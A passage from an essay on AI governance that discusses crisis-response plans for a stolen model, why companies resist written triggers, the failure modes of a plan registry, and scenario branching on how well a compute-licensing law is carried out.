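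Suppose thieves have copied a powerful model and are running it on rented servers. The AI company plans to ask the cloud provider to search for the model. The cloud provider will search a customer's servers only if it receives a court order. The government agency will apply for a court order only once it has evidence of which servers to search, and only the cloud provider can supply that evidence. Each plan looks sensible to the people who wrote it, but if all three are followed, nobody searches the servers. A reviewer who read the three plans together could notice this in a few minutes.

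### Why companies resist

Mengesha expects companies to be reluctant to make such commitments. The benefits of preparing for a crisis are spread across society, while the costs fall on the company that slows down, limits a product or pays staff to stand by. Companies also gain market share by moving fast. Vague promises leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. A written trigger exposes the trade-offs managers have made and limits what they can decide later.

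Good triggers are also hard to write and maintain. If a trigger is too sensitive, false alarms damage its credibility and people press for a looser one, but if it isn't sensitive enough, harm builds up unnoticed. Somebody also has to keep collecting the data, and without steady funding, continuous monitoring becomes occasional.

Uncertainty about other people makes these problems worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. He also mentions that Anthropic allows for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This commitment has the published, conditional form he wants, but it relaxes safeguards instead of helping anyone respond to an accident.

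To overcome the resistance, he suggests that companies with better plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to compete for government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if their own trigger was met and they failed to act. But an authority imposing these terms would itself need staff, money and political support, and the companies that dislike written triggers would presumably lobby against it.

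Mengesha therefore also describes a minimum version, which needs only some well-chosen scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises. It could start in one country or among a few companies. He argues that it is better to start with an imperfect arrangement than to wait for a perfect one, which is probably right for a first attempt. But the organisations most willing to join are likely to be the best prepared already, so the first plans may show few of the important gaps.

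He acknowledges several ways the registry could fail. Organisations might file detailed plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, which might make everyone feel safer than they should. The panel might choose too few scenarios, or so many that nobody can prepare properly. Companies could press the panel to ignore certain threats, and officials could press it to add threats that enlarge their own powers. Regular drills would expose some of the empty plans, if the organisers test whether the standby team exists and responds when called.

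He doesn't estimate how much work this would take. If 20 organisations each wrote plans for 10 scenarios and spent two working days on each plan, the writing would take 400 working days, or nearly two person-years, not counting review. That is less than Plan A seems to have taken, but busy people in security and operations would have to do most of it.

### Branching on execution

Most AI scenario sets branch on technology and the balance of power, but Convergence Analysis also allows the status of a policy to be a parameter. It points out that one actor may be able to change a condition that is fixed for another. A planner can therefore keep the technology the same in every branch and vary how well people carry out the policy.

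To test the licensing law, the planner assumes that AI progresses at the same speed in every branch and that the compute threshold is in the right place, so any difference in the result must come from execution. The planner then asks whether the government adopts the law, the agency gets its staff, companies obey, officials keep enforcing it, and the law survives a change of government.

If the legislature drops the bill, the planner can look for a measure that needs no new law, such as making companies report large runs before they can win a government contract. If the law passes, the next branch point comes a year later, when the agency has either 40 engineers or only its original staff of 12. Staffing affects the branch after that, which is whether companies comply. If a company knows that no one at the agency can read a server log, it takes little risk by splitting a training run in two,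 so companies are much less likely to comply in the understaffed branch.

The last branch, in which the opposition wins an election, depends heavily on the earlier ones. By the fourth year, inspectors are either still visiting data centres or relying on forms. If the agency has a record of catching cheats and some companies prefer clear rules, the new minister may leave it alone. If the minister finds that it hasn't inspected anything for eighteen months, abolishing it will look like a sensible way to save money.

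Five yes-or-no questions give 17 combinations of answers, because the other four arise only if the law passes. Writing out three or four of these should be enough, provided that one ends badly after a good start and another recovers from a bad one. In a recovery, for instance, an accident in the second year might persuade the finance ministry to pay for the engineers it had refused.

Rough odds can show which branch deserves the most attention. Suppose the law has passed, the agency has a 60% chance of getting its staff, and each later step has a 70% chance if the earlier ones went well. The chance that everything works is then about 21%. The reporting rule would then rank ahead of the cap with a fallback on the scores in the regret table, but by less than one point. If better pay raised the chance of full staffing to 80%, the overall chance would be 27% and the cap with a fallback would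 move ahead. The scores are invented, so differences this small mean little, but the change in ranking suggests that the official should find out whether the agency can hire engineers before choosing between the two policies.

Scenario planners can address much of the objection without abandoning their method, because a story about how a policy fails in practice is still a scenario. But they also need help from other methods. A pre-mortem with inspectors and company lawyers is a better source of possible failures than a writer's imagination, and an official can't learn from a story about one policy whether another would have done better.

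Keeping the technology fixed also hides the effects of faster AI progress, which would make engineers harder to hire and leave less time for court cases. After writing the branches, the planner should rewrite the most worrying ones twice, once assuming fast progress and once assuming slow progress. Four branches would produce eight one-page stories, which two people could probably write in a week. They should spend part of that week with someone who has run an inspectorate.
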